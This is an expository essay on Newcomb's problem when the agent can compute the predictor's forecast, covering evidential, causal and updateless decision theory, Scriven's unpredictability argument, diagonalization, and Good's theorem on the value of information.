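# Refusing to simulate the predictor in Newcomb's problem

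## Newcomb's problem and an agent that can compute the prediction

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its beliefs and goals. The physicist William Newcomb invented it in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one holding $1,000 and an opaque one holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take only the opaque box ("one-box") or take both ("two-box"). A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast the choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected one-boxing and left it empty if it expected two-boxing. The agent knows these rules but not the forecast.

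| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent one-boxes | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent two-boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In most discussions of Newcomb's problem, the agent can't learn the prediction until the boxes are open. Suppose the agent has enough computing power to run the predictor's calculation, or an equivalent one, and so learn the prediction before choosing. Learning it seems to cost the agent almost a million dollars, even though more knowledge ought to help or at least do no harm. An agent that notices this may prefer not to run the calculation. Whether that preference makes sense depends partly on what the agent should do in the ordinary problem, which people have disagreed about from the start.

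### Two arguments and a threshold

Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more in either column of the table, so decision theorists say that two-boxing dominates one-boxing. This argument doesn't depend on how accurate the predictor is. The argument for one-boxing does, because it relies on the predictor's record that people who take one box nearly always leave with $1,000,000, while people who take both nearly always leave with $1,000.

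In *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), Gardner gave Nozick his Scientific American column to answer readers' letters about the puzzle. Among the readers who sent the first 148 letters, 89 favoured taking one box and 37 favoured taking both. Most of the others thought the set-up was impossible or contradictory, and five proposed some way of cheating. By contrast, in a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39 percent chose both boxes and 31 percent chose one.

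Evidential decision theory (EDT) turns the one-boxers' argument into a rule: choose the act with the best expected result conditional on choosing it. Let p be the predictor's accuracy, meaning the probability that the prediction matches what the agent does, whichever act it chooses. An agent that one-boxes finds the million with probability p, so its expected winnings are

p × 1,000,000.

An agent that two-boxes finds the million only if the predictor erred, which has probability 1 − p, and collects the visible $1,000 in any case. Its expected winnings are

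(1 − p) × 1,000,000 + 1,000.

The expected values of one-boxing and two-boxing are equal when 2,000,000 × p = 1,001,000, or p = 0.5005. Above that accuracy, an agent following EDT takes one box. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of 95 percent accuracy, where one-boxing is worth 950,000 and two-boxing 51,000. Many of Gardner's correspondents found the same cutoff and thought it settled the matter. Nozick pointed out that they had assumed an extra dollar is worth as much to a millionaire as to anyone else; without that assumption, the cutoff changes.

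Let a be the probability that the opaque box is full if the agent one-boxes, and b the probability that it is full if the agent two-boxes. One-boxing has the higher expected payoff whenever a − b is more than 1,000 ÷ 1,000,000, or 0.001, so a predictor barely better than a coin toss is good enough. But once the agent knows what is in the box, a and b are equal, because the agent is certain of the contents whichever act it considers. An agent following EDT that learns the prediction therefore takes both boxes.

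### Why causal decision theorists reject the sum

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act that would cause the best expected result, holding fixed what the act cannot cause. By the time the agent chooses, nothing it does can change what is in the opaque box. Let q be the agent's probability that the box is full. Then one-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for every value of q, so the predictor's accuracy does not affect the choice.

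On this view, EDT's mistake is to let q change with the act. Choosing one box is good evidence that the box is full, but it doesn't cause the box to be full. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, Robert Stalnaker proposed the remedy in a 1972 letter to David Lewis. He suggested weighting each outcome by the probability that it *would* follow if the agent acted, instead of its probability given that the agent acts.

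Nozick gave an example to show how badly evidential reasoning can go wrong. A man does not know which of two men is his father. One of them died young of an inherited disease, and the gene for it also inclines people towards scholarship. The son would rather be an academic than a professional baseball player, but he reasons that becoming an academic would be evidence that he carries the gene, so he takes up baseball. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild", since the son's career cannot change who his father was.

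Another argument for two-boxing applies more directly to an agent that can compute the prediction. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* has the agent imagine a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and wants the agent to do well. The friend will advise taking both boxes whether the opaque box is empty or full. The agent knows this without hearing the advice and, according to the argument, should follow it. An agent that can simulate the predictor can work out what the friend would see and give itself the same advice.

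One-boxers answer that people who follow the friend's advice end up poor. Defenders of CDT reply that two-boxers do as well as anyone could with the boxes they face, and that the predictor offers better boxes to people who will choose badly. The textbook compares one-boxers to business-class passengers, who are richer than economy passengers but did not become rich by buying their tickets. Some defenders also grant that a rational person would cultivate a disposition to one-box before the predictor makes its prediction. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they still hold that the act of one-boxing is irrational when the time comes to choose.

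Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, argue that a predictor differs from a gene because it builds a model of the agent and reads off what the agent will do. They illustrate this with an agent that follows CDT. It would eagerly make a binding promise to one-box if the promise took effect before the prediction, but it would see no point in a binding promise not to smoke in an imaginary world where smoking merely accompanies a lesion that causes cancer. This seems a fair reply to the analogy between predictors and genes, though a causal decision theorist can accept it and still take both boxes once the predictor has left.

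### Choosing a policy

Updateless decision theory (UDT) makes the advance promise part of the choice itself. In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), Wei Dai, who first proposed the theory, asks the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm S, which receives an input X, consisting of all its memories and observations, and must return an output. Any other program that runs S on the same input, or runs something logically equivalent, will get the same output. So the algorithm should pick the output that gives the best overall results when all of those programs return it, and a good predictor's model of the agent is one of them. Choosing one box determines both what the model returns and what the agent does, so an agent following UDT takes one box.

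*Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) describes a later form of the procedure in two steps. Before looking at any input, the agent calculates the expected utility of every possible mapping from inputs to outputs and keeps the best one. When an input arrives, the agent looks up the corresponding output in that mapping. Such a mapping is a policy, a rule that fixes what the agent will do for each thing it might learn.

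UDT and EDT differ when both boxes are transparent. Suppose the predictor puts $1,000,000 in one box if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 in the other box behind on seeing the million. An agent following EDT that sees the million takes both boxes, because $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000. A reliable predictor would have foreseen this, so such an agent will hardly ever see the million. An agent following UDT compares policies by their expected value before it saw the boxes. One-boxing on seeing the million is worth about $1,000,000 as a policy, and two-boxing about $1,000, so the agent takes only the box with the million.

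The theory's implications are less clear when the agent calculates the prediction itself. The agent can choose its policy before taking in any observations, but a calculation is part of its own thinking, and may be part of the thinking that selects the policy. Dai left the handling of mathematical uncertainty as an open problem and used a placeholder, a "mathematical intuition subroutine", to supply the probabilities. Gary Drescher's 2010 "agent simulates predictor" problem exploits this gap.

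### A predictor that runs a copy, and a predictor that reasons about the method

The predictor might make its forecast by running a complete copy of the agent and watching what the copy does. Aaronson argues in *Dude, it's like you read my mind* that any reliable predictor must do something like this, because an agent can base its choice on anything at all. He imagines a chooser who thinks of a summer camp, a disliked counsellor and a hidden candy bar, counts 27 letters in the three phrases, and takes one box because 27 is odd. To forecast that choice, the predictor would need the whole train of thought.

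If Aaronson is right, the agent cannot tell whether it is the original or the copy, which gives even a follower of CDT a reason to one-box. The essay *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* develops this argument. Let c be the agent's probability that it is the copy, and suppose the copy cares about the original's winnings. One-boxing causes the predictor to add $1,000,000 if the agent is the copy, and forfeits $1,000 if it is the original. One-boxing therefore has the higher expected payoff whenever c is greater than 1 in 1,001.

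A predictor can also reason about the agent's general method without running the agent. Someone who knows only that an agent follows CDT can use the short argument above to predict that it will two-box, however much computing power it has. A commenter on Aaronson's post pointed out that if Aaronson's solution became famous, the predictor would only have to check whether a person knew and accepted it. Earlier in the thread, the same commenter had objected that the predictor need only forecast the choice of box, and Aaronson had answered that a person *could* base that choice on any inner feeling or childhood memory. That is true, but a predictor can do well against the agents it actually meets without being able to predict every possible agent. EDT recommends one-boxing as long as the predictor's accuracy is above 0.5005.

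An agent can compute the prediction only if the predictor reasons about the agent's method. Suppose instead that the predictor runs the agent step by step to the end, and the agent does the same to the predictor before choosing. Each then needs more steps than the other, so neither finishes unless one of them stops early or finds a shortcut. A short argument about the agent's method is such a shortcut. A predictor that relies on one can be right even if it is far weaker than the agent, which makes it easy for the agent to simulate.

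### The puzzle

One of Gardner's readers, the magazine editor Robert Pitkin, proposed bringing a device that scans the boxes and taking only those with money in them. He thought the predictor could not have anticipated this. Nozick asked what prevents the predictor from taking the device into account. Simulating the predictor is scanning the box by calculation, so the same question applies.

An agent that simulates the predictor learns whether the opaque box is full. If it is full, two-boxing pays $1,001,000 and one-boxing pays $1,000,000. If it is empty, two-boxing pays $1,000 and one-boxing pays nothing. Both CDT and EDT therefore tell the agent to take both boxes. A predictor that foresees this leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent gets only $1,000. Looking ahead, the agent would rather not simulate. Without knowing what is in the box, it could one-box, at least if it follows EDT,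 and a predictor that foresaw this would have put the million in the box. But the predictor also foresees whether the agent will simulate and what it will do afterward, so the agent cannot surprise it by refusing. If the predictor expected the agent to simulate and take both boxes, the opaque box is already empty, and refusing to simulate will not fill it. Can the agent do better by refusing to simulate if the predictor has already forecast that refusal?

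### What an agent might want from refusing

An agent refuses to simulate the predictor when it could run the predictor's computation but decides without doing so. Agents might refuse for quite different reasons, and arguments about refusal often go wrong by switching from one reason to another.

An agent might skip the calculation that the predictor expects it to run, hoping to become unpredictable. Under Nozick's rules, it can't do this by choosing at random, because the predictor leaves the opaque box empty for anyone it expects to randomize. Aaronson shows that randomizing doesn't help even without this penalty. Suppose the agent one-boxes with probability r, and the predictor, knowing r but not how the coin will land, fills the box with the same probability. The expected winnings are 1,000,000 × r + 1,000 × (1 − r), which is highest when r = 1. A fair coin gives expected winnings of $500,500,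 about half of what a dependable one-boxer gets.

An agent may also refuse to simulate the predictor to avoid learning the prediction. An agent following EDT has reason to one-box only while its choice is still evidence about what is in the opaque box. If it expects to take both boxes once it learns the prediction, it may want to avoid learning it, and may even pay to stay ignorant. An agent following CDT no longer has this motive at the moment of choice, because it takes both boxes whether or not it knows the prediction.

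The agent may also refuse to simulate the predictor because it wants to be easy to predict. A weak predictor cannot follow a long calculation. If it fills the box only when it can confirm that the agent will one-box, an agent that reaches one-boxing by short, transparent reasoning has an advantage, and refusing to simulate might keep the reasoning short. This motive is close to the opposite of wanting to be unpredictable, and it also differs from wanting to stay ignorant of the prediction. An agent with the fixed rule "one-box, whatever I find out" could simulate the predictor and still be easy to predict. A weak predictor would find it very hard to predict an agent that never looks at the prediction but decides by some enormous calculation about another matter.

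## From 1965: computing a prediction in order to defy it

An agent might refuse to simulate the predictor in the hope of becoming unpredictable. Philosophers were already arguing about what makes an agent unpredictable before Nozick published Newcomb's problem. They concentrated on computing the prediction and then doing something else, a method that an agent cannot use if it refuses to simulate.

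### Scriven's argument

Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, started from predictions that fail because people find out about them. For example, an insurer turns down a motorist with a terrible record. The motorist can see that the insurer expects another accident, and may drive carefully enough to prevent it. Psychologists knew that announcing a prediction could spoil it, but they could keep it secret. Scriven argued that secrecy doesn't help against people who can work out the prediction for themselves.

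Scriven called people contrapredictive when they care more about doing something unpredicted than about any difference between their options. Such a person could pick at random from n options, which would leave the predictor a 1 in n chance of being right. Working out the prediction and picking something else removes that chance. If surprising the predictor is worth u, this improves on picking at random by u ÷ n, so the improvement is largest when there are only two options.

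The proof assumes that the chooser decides rationally between at least two options, is contrapredictive, and knows what information the predictor has. It also assumes that the chooser has enough time and computing power to draw any relevant conclusion from that information before choosing. Suppose the information implies, correctly, that the chooser will take option A. The chooser can draw the same conclusion and so knows that the predictor expects A. The chooser then takes a different option, which contradicts the supposition. The information must therefore imply either a false prediction or none at all.

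One objection is that this begs the question, because someone about whom we knew everything would have to do what we predicted. Scriven answered with an experiment. A predictor announces whether a subject will turn his head left or right, and the subject turns it the other way. Perhaps an omniscient predictor would have announced the opposite direction, and the subject could not have defied that announcement. But even a guesser has a one in two chance of making the same announcement as the omniscient predictor, so the chance of never matching it in ten rounds is 1 in 1,024.

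The proof doesn't cover a predictor who has information the chooser doesn't know about. Scriven advised anyone who obtains such information in a war to save it for a large gain, since acting on it may reveal it. He also noted that a computer would do as well as a person, because it is simple to program one to be contrapredictive. He concluded that determinism, the view that exact laws govern everything that happens, does not imply that anyone could predict it all.

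### Time for both to finish

In 1966 Lewis and Richardson replied, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, that the proof has a hidden premise. They rejected the popular suggestion that the predictor should make a prediction and then reverse it, because however often the predictor reverses itself, the agent can reproduce the final prediction and defy it. Their own objection was about the amount of calculation. To show that the agent is unpredictable in principle, and hasn't merely met a weak predictor, Scriven must allow the predictor enough calculation to finish its prediction and the agent enough to reproduce it. But the amount each needs depends on how much the other does, and there may be no pair of amounts that is enough for both. Lewis and Richardson called the assumption that such a pair exists the Compatibility Premise, and saw no reason to accept it.

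To see the difficulty, suppose an agent has to turn left or right and a predictor has to forecast which. Each simulates the other, spending one step for every step it simulates, and then needs 10 more steps to act on the result. If only 10 steps remain and the simulation is still running, the agent gives up and turns left, and the predictor gives up and forecasts left.

| Agent's steps | Predictor's steps | What happens |
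|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1,000 | The predictor gives up and forecasts left at step 1,000. The agent sees this and turns right at step 1,010. |
| 1,000 | 5,000 | The agent gives up and turns left at step 1,000. The predictor sees this and correctly forecasts left at step 1,010. |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | Both give up. The forecast is right only because both happen to fall back on left. |

Whichever has many more steps wins. Extra steps never let both simulations finish, because each would have to end 10 steps after the other.

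So for any predictor there can be an agent that defies it, and for any agent there can be a predictor that forecasts it correctly. Scriven wanted the much stronger claim that a single agent could defy every possible predictor. Lewis and Richardson considered rescuing this claim with an agent that can calculate without limit and postpones its choice until it has finished calculating. But predictors could then be unlimited too, and if the agent and predictor each waited for the other to finish, neither would ever stop.

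I think this decisively answers Scriven's general conclusion, but the first row of the table still holds. An agent with far more computing power than a particular predictor can defy that predictor. A third party with 10,000 steps, whose forecast the agent isn't trying to reproduce, can still predict the same agent.

### A program that reverses its own forecast

Scriven's chooser can be written as a short program. Let P be any program that takes a description of another program and always stops with a forecast of its output, either 0 or 1. Then define a program D with three instructions:

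1. Get a copy of D's own code.
2. Run P on that code.
3. Output 1 if P's forecast is 0, and 0 if it is 1.

A result in the theory of computation, Kleene's recursion theorem, guarantees that a program can obtain its own code in this way. P is wrong about D whichever forecast it gives. The third instruction is a diagonal step: it does the opposite of whatever a given computation forecasts. (In 2012 Vladimir Nesov proposed using a diagonal step to help a weak predictor instead of defeating it.)

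*Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (Wani, Perales-Eceiza and colleagues, 2026) turns D into a design for a laboratory experiment. A photon passes through a device with two detectors, and the predictor must forecast which one will click. The controller runs the predictor on a description of the whole experiment, then adjusts the device so that the other detector clicks. This works against any deterministic predictor with a fixed time limit. To keep the machine predictable, engineers would stop the controller from using a forecast of the current run to set anything that affects that run's result, which is what an agent gives up when it refuses to simulate the predictor.

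Turing's proof about the halting problem has the same structure. The halting problem is to determine, for any program, whether it will eventually stop. If some program H could always do this, one could write a program D that runs H on D's own code, loops forever if H predicts that D will stop, and stops if H predicts that D will loop forever. H would be wrong about D, so no such H exists.

Real decisions have deadlines, which changes the result. Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, considers deciders that must answer yes or no within T steps, with silence counting as no. Anyone can find out what such a decider will do by running it for T steps. But if a general method could forecast every such decider within T steps, a decider could apply the method to itself and reverse the answer, still within the limit, and the method would be wrong. Any method that works for all deciders must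 therefore sometimes take longer than the decider it is forecasting. Lloyd also says that predicting a decision takes, on average, at least as much effort as making it, but the proof doesn't establish this.

The predictor in Newcomb's problem has an easier job because it only has to predict the agent it faces, a point made in the forum thread *Newcomb's paradox assumes the halting problem is decidable*.

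### What the agent gives up by refusing

Askell (2019), in *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, considers what this kind of argument implies for people who are making up their minds. Some philosophers hold that you can't assign a probability to an act while you are deciding whether to do it. Askell proposes only that accurate prediction is not *always* possible, but she extends this to predictions that other people make. She suggests that if an agent is free to choose, even full information about the agent and its situation won't always make its choice predictable, although the agent uses no randomness.

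Her example is a machine that predicts what people will do next with 99 percent accuracy. Bob is a rebel: he avoids any act to which a prediction gives a probability of at least 50 percent, and does it if the probability is lower. The machine does very well with Bob until the researchers ask it to forecast what he will do after seeing its forecast. Askell traces the trouble to three assumptions that can't all be true:

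- *Prediction*: some process accurately predicts the outcome of every process.
- *Rebellion*: some process, given a prediction of its own behaviour, always does something else.
- *Co-implementation*: someone successfully runs the second process with the first one inside it.

People usually take the halting problem as a reason to reject the first assumption, and the grandfather paradox, in which a time traveller sets out to kill his own grandfather, as a reason to reject the second. Few people reject the third, since there is often no independent reason why the two processes could not run together. Askell is inclined to accept that prediction has this limit, and doubts that it should worry us much, because it appears where a prediction affects the behaviour it predicts.

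Nobody shows the agent the forecast in Newcomb's problem, so the agent's choice can depend on it only if the agent computes it or works it out in some other way. By refusing to simulate the predictor, the agent makes Co-implementation false in its own case. It may be as inclined as Bob to defy a forecast, but it doesn't know what the forecast is, so the diagonal argument no longer gives any reason to expect the forecast to be wrong. Some of the readers who wrote to Gardner hoped to decide on one box while the predictor was still watching and then switch to two at the last minute. Nozick commented that they underestimated the predictor. It can forecast a change of mind, and it can forecast a refusal to simulate in the same way.

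Simulating doesn't make an agent unpredictable either. That depends on what the agent does with the forecast. There are four possible rules:

| Rule after computing the forecast | Which forecasts would be correct | Winnings if the forecast is one-boxing | Winnings if the forecast is two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box regardless | One-boxing | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-box regardless | Two-boxing | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
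| Do what the forecast says | Either | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Do the opposite | Neither | $1,001,000 | $0 |

*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) discusses the last two rules for the version with transparent boxes, where the agent can see the prediction without computing it. Only the last rule defeats the predictor. An agent that simulates the predictor and then takes both boxes whatever it finds, as CDT and EDT recommend, is perfectly predictable.

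### When the predictor cannot tell

The agent in Newcomb's problem wants money, not unpredictability for its own sake. An agent that follows the last rule in the table gets $1,001,000 if the box is full and nothing if it is empty. No forecast of this agent can be correct, so its winnings depend on what the predictor does when it has no reliable forecast. Rummens (2022), in *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability*, points out that a predictor that declines to give a prediction has still failed to predict. But the box must still be either full or empty, and if it is empty, the agent gets nothing even though the predictor failed.

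A contributor to the forum thread suggests that the predictor should fill the box only if it successfully predicts that the agent will one-box. Under this rule, the defiant agent finds the box empty, does the opposite of what an empty box implies, and leaves with nothing. If it gives up its defiance, it gets $1,000. The agent now has a reason to be easy to predict. If the predictor instead filled the box whenever it was in doubt, defiance would pay $1,001,000, so the argument against escaping prediction depends on the box being left empty in cases of doubt.

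Nozick's rule already leaves the box empty for agents that the predictor expects to choose at random. Neal sees no good reason for the restriction and compares it to leaving the box empty for anyone whose reasoning involves logarithms.

Without a rule like Nozick's, an agent can win more by randomizing. Suppose the predictor knows how likely the agent is to one-box, but not how the coin will land, and puts the million in the box whenever that probability is at least one half. An agent that one-boxes with probability 0.51 always finds the million, and 49 percent of the time it also collects the extra $1,000. Its expected winnings are $1,000,490, slightly more than the $1,000,000 a dependable one-boxer gets. Under Nozick's rule, the same agent's expected winnings are only $490.

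Neal also shows that randomizing changes what accuracy means. In his example, half of the people one-box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. A predictor who can tell the two groups apart and forecasts the likelier choice for each is right 80 percent of the time. But someone who has settled on 0.8 can infer, without simulating anything, that the box is full. The forecast will be right if that person ends up taking one box and wrong if they take both. Since the box is full either way, the evidential argument for one-boxing no longer applies.

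You can also choose in a way that feels random without using a coin. Neal's example is to take one box if the digits of your phone number add up to an even number, which you probably don't know until you work it out. A predictor able to simulate your thoughts in detail could add up the digits too. A weaker one might be unable to tell what you would do, and if it leaves the box empty when in doubt, you would lose the million even though you never tried to simulate the predictor.

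## Declining to learn the prediction: what ignorance is worth

An agent that refuses to simulate the predictor stays ignorant of what is in the opaque box, though refusing doesn't make the agent unpredictable. Simulating the predictor amounts to looking inside the box, so whether to refuse is one case of the more general question of whether it can ever make sense to turn down free, accurate information.

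### Good's theorem

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, under standard assumptions, getting free information before choosing never lowers your expected utility, and raises it if there is any chance that the information will change your choice. Frank Ramsey had sketched a version of the proof in an unpublished note in the 1920s, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points to another forerunner in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

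Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* illustrates the theorem with a bet on a racehorse. Suppose the bet wins or loses $1 and the horse has an even chance of winning, so betting is worth nothing on average. A tipster, who is as likely to predict a win as a loss, offers a free forecast. The horse wins 70 percent of the time after a favourable tip and 30 percent of the time after an unfavourable one. A gambler who bets only after a favourable tip makes an average of 40 cents per bet. Half the tips are favourable, so listening is worth 20 cents on average. If the tips were useless, listening would do no harm, because the gambler could ignore them.

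The general proof compares two quantities. Let e be a possible result of looking, and let EU(A | e) be the expected utility of act A after the agent sees e.

- Choosing now is worth the maximum, over acts A, of Σ P(e) × EU(A | e).
- Looking first is worth Σ P(e) × (the maximum, over acts A, of EU(A | e)).

Looking first is at least as good as choosing now, because someone who looks can pick the best act for each result, while someone who chooses now has to pick a single act for all of them.

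In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms states the proof's assumptions. Looking must not change anything that the outcome depends on. Costello breaks this condition in an Abbott and Costello film when he has to keep a match dry and lights it to check, which uses it up. The person must also expect to draw the right conclusion from what they see and then choose the best act given that conclusion. A prisoner who expects a worm in his brain to make him believe the opposite of every result has a good reason not to look.

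The theorem is about observation, and simulating the predictor is calculation, but Skyrms extends the theorem to people who only think, if they trust the process. This means that if they suppose thinking will leave them 80 percent confident of something, they must already be 80 percent confident of it on that supposition. Ulysses doesn't trust the Sirens in this way. He expects their song to convince him that the rocks are safe, so he avoids hearing it. An agent that can simulate the predictor doesn't have this worry, because the calculation will give it the truth about the box.

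Even so, the theorem fails for evidential decision theory (EDT). Skyrms imagines an experimenter who offers a peek under the opaque box and warns that the predictions are just as accurate for people who get this offer. An agent following EDT expects that if it peeks, it will take both boxes whatever it sees. Taking both is evidence that the opaque box is empty, so the agent turns the offer down.

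The blog post *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* traces the error to a step in Good's proof that uses the same probabilities for what the agent will see, whatever the agent plans to do. Under EDT, these probabilities depend on the plan. If the predictor is 90 percent accurate, the box is full with probability 0.9 given that the agent one-boxes without looking, but only 0.1 given that it looks and takes both. An agent that is certain it will one-box without looking is therefore 90 percent confident that the box is full. Using that probability in Good's formula gives looking first an expected value of 0.9 × 1,001,000 + 0.1 × 1,000, or $901,000. Agents who actually look and take both boxes average $101,000.

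In this failure, the agent's plan changes the evidence about where the money already was. Looking at the box doesn't empty it, so the money stays where it is, as Good's proof requires.

### Four plans

The expected winnings of an agent facing a predictor with accuracy p = 0.9 depend on its plan as follows:

| Plan | Calculation | Expected winnings |
|---|---|---|
| Don't look, one-box | 0.9 × 1,000,000 | $900,000 |
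| Don't look, two-box | 0.1 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 | $101,000 |
| Look, then two-box | 0.1 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 | $101,000 |
| Look, then one-box regardless | 0.9 × 1,000,000 | $900,000 |

These figures assume that the predictor is 90 percent accurate about the agents following each plan, which is a stronger assumption than 90 percent accuracy overall. Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, quotes Robert Stalnaker recalling that when he first encountered the puzzle, he thought almost everyone would obviously take both boxes, so a predictor could be right about 90 percent of the time by always predicting two-boxing. That predictor would leave the opaque box empty for everybody, and no plan would be worth more than $1,000.

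In this table, looking doesn't change the agent's payoff if the agent makes the same choice either way. Taking both boxes loses the agent $799,000, so looking is harmful only if it leads the agent to take both.

Ahmed and Salow reach a similar conclusion from a case with no predictor in it. A clock has no markings and a single hand with 60 possible positions. At a glance, you can tell the hand's position to within one either way. You can bet that the position is odd or that it is even. Each bet costs 60 cents and pays $1 if it wins. If the hand is at 53, your glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 open, and two of those three are even, so you buy the losing bet. The same thing happens wherever the hand is. You can work this out beforehand, so you know you would respond badly to what you saw, and you shouldn't look. The argument depends on a disputed view of perception, on which you don't know exactly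 what evidence a glance has given you.

They propose a weaker principle that still holds in such cases: it never hurts to be able to choose how your act will depend on the answer to a question, because one of your options is to do the same thing whatever the answer is. Looking first is good advice only when it gives you that ability. An agent following EDT doesn't gain that ability by looking into Newcomb's box. Before looking, it would choose to one-box whatever it saw, but once it sees the contents it takes both boxes.

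### What each theory would pay

Before deciding whether to look, an agent following EDT values refusal at $900,000 and looking at $101,000. It would therefore pay up to $799,000 not to look. For a predictor of accuracy p, the most it would pay is

(2p − 1) × 1,000,000 − 1,000.

This comes to $199,000 at 60 percent accuracy and $979,000 at 99 percent. The increase is strange, because an agent that plans to one-box against a 99 percent accurate predictor is already 99 percent sure that the box is full. It has very little left to learn, yet it would pay almost the whole million to avoid learning it.

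The calculation breaks down if the predictor is perfect. An agent that sees the million can then infer that it will one-box, so two-boxing has probability zero. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that the usual formula for conditional probability gives zero divided by zero for an act the agent knows it won't perform. The standard claim that an EDT agent takes both boxes once it knows their contents therefore holds only if there is at least a small chance that the predictor has made a mistake.

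The payment looks absurd to a causal decision theorist. If the box is full, an agent that pays $799,000 to avoid looking and then one-boxes leaves with $201,000. With the same full box, it could have looked for free, taken both boxes and left with $1,001,000.

Defenders of EDT can borrow a reply from another dispute. Ahmed and Salow discuss people whose attitude to risk makes them willing to pay a bookie to withhold information. Some philosophers deny that these people waste their money, because they know they wouldn't take the free option they seem to pass up if they heard the information. Likewise, an agent following EDT can't get the $900,000 by looking and then one-boxing, because it knows that it wouldn't one-box after looking. This explains why the agent pays, but it also implies that the agent is paying to avoid its own later choice, which is an uncomfortable result for a theory of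 rational choice.

Ignorance may also be hard to maintain. Some defenders of EDT have suggested that a decision should still look best once you know you are about to make it. On their view, an agent about to one-box already knows its own inclination, which provides all the evidence about the box that the act would have provided. One-boxing then adds no further evidence that the money is there, so the agent should take both boxes. Skyrms doubts that self-knowledge has this effect, but argues that even if it does, EDT may recommend not taking it into account. An agent in that position would have to avoid reflecting on its own intentions as well as avoiding the simulation.

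Under CDT, the agent gains nothing from ignorance once the predictor has made its prediction. It takes both boxes whatever it knows about the prediction, so it wouldn't pay to learn it or to avoid learning it.

Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, accept that agents like this end up poorer. They conclude that irrational people will get rich if a good predictor rewards predicted irrationality, and *Why Ain'cha Rich* quotes this conclusion in defence of two-boxing. By this standard, the agent that pays to stay ignorant is trying to win a prize that the predictor has already awarded or withheld.

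CDT sometimes recommends declining free information. Skyrms argues that Good's theorem holds for CDT in general, but *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* disputes this with the following case. Before choosing between a black box and a white box, you may look out of the window to see whether it is raining. A reliable predictor has put $1 in the black box if she expected you to look, and $2 in the white box if she didn't. You think the two predictions are equally likely. If you don't look, you take the white box, which is worth $1 on average. If you do look, you become confident that she expected it and take the black box, which by your present estimate is worth 50 cents. The weather has nothing to do with the money. Your decision to look is evidence about the prediction, and you would act on that evidence in a way that you now think is a mistake. In Newcomb's problem this can't happen to an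 agent following CDT, because it takes both boxes whatever it believes about the prediction.

Suppose the same agent can bind itself to one-box before the predictor has made its prediction, and the predictor takes the binding into account. Binding itself then causes its expected winnings to rise from $101,000 to $900,000, so it would pay up to $799,000 to do so, the same sum that an agent following EDT would pay for ignorance. Binding itself only not to look would be useless, since it would still take both boxes.

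### Looking and one-boxing anyway

An agent following updateless decision theory one-boxes even after learning the prediction, without having made a binding promise. It compares policies before updating on what it sees, and the policy "one-box whatever I see" is worth $900,000 at 90 percent accuracy, the same as one-boxing in ignorance. The agent would therefore pay nothing to avoid learning the prediction.

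An agent that follows that policy leaves with nothing one time in ten, when it looks, finds the box empty and takes it anyway, although $1,000 was in plain view. If it instead one-boxed only when it saw the million, it would do whatever was forecast. Either forecast would then be correct, so requiring the predictor to be right wouldn't determine which forecast the predictor makes.

Gary Drescher's version of the problem, in which both boxes are transparent, removes this gap. The predictor has to work out what the agent would do on seeing the million, and fills the box if the answer is that it would take only that box. If the agent would have done so but the predictor leaves the box empty, the predictor has made a mistake, even though the agent then takes both boxes. An agent can now safely one-box when it sees the million and two-box when it doesn't. Against a predictor that is right about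 this 90 percent of the time, its expected winnings are

0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 1,000 = $900,100.

This is $100 more than it would get by one-boxing without looking. So free information again has a small positive value, provided the agent decides beforehand how it will respond to each thing it might see.

Under CDT and EDT, an agent that sees the million should still take everything. Defenders of these theories can grant that it pays to be an agent that leaves the $1,000 but deny that this is a reason to leave it once the million is there, so comparing expected winnings can't settle the disagreement.

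An agent can imagine having seen an empty box when the box was full. But if it learns the prediction by calculating it, it is much less clear how the agent should imagine the calculation giving a different result from the one it must give. Dai left this problem open, and Demski and Garrabrant list it as unsolved.

### A predictor that notices only the refusal

A predictor might be able to tell that an agent will refuse to look, but not what the agent will do next. Suppose the predictor has probability q of being right about whether the agent will refuse or look, whichever the agent does, and fills the box if it expects a refusal. The calculations in the rest of this subsection are original to this report.

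| Plan | Expected winnings | At q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to look, one-box | q × 1,000,000 | $900,000 |
| Refuse to look, two-box | q × 1,000,000 + 1,000 | $901,000 |
| Look, one-box | (1 − q) × 1,000,000 | $100,000 |
| Look, two-box | (1 − q) × 1,000,000 + 1,000 | $101,000 |

The best plan is to refuse and then take both boxes. An agent following EDT will do this because its refusal is good evidence that the box is full, and taking the extra $1,000 is no evidence that the box is empty, since the predictor knows nothing about the later choice. UDT recommends the same plan. An agent following CDT also takes both boxes, but it sees no point in refusing once the predictor has acted. For agents following EDT or UDT, refusing is worthwhile whenever q is above one half, because it costs nothing.

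The predictor may have had a sensible reason for its rule, since agents following EDT one-box in the ordinary problem as long as they stay ignorant of the prediction. But they one-box because their choice is evidence about the prediction. If the predictor goes by the refusal alone, the choice is no longer evidence, so these agents have no reason to one-box and their ignorance is no longer a reliable sign that they will.

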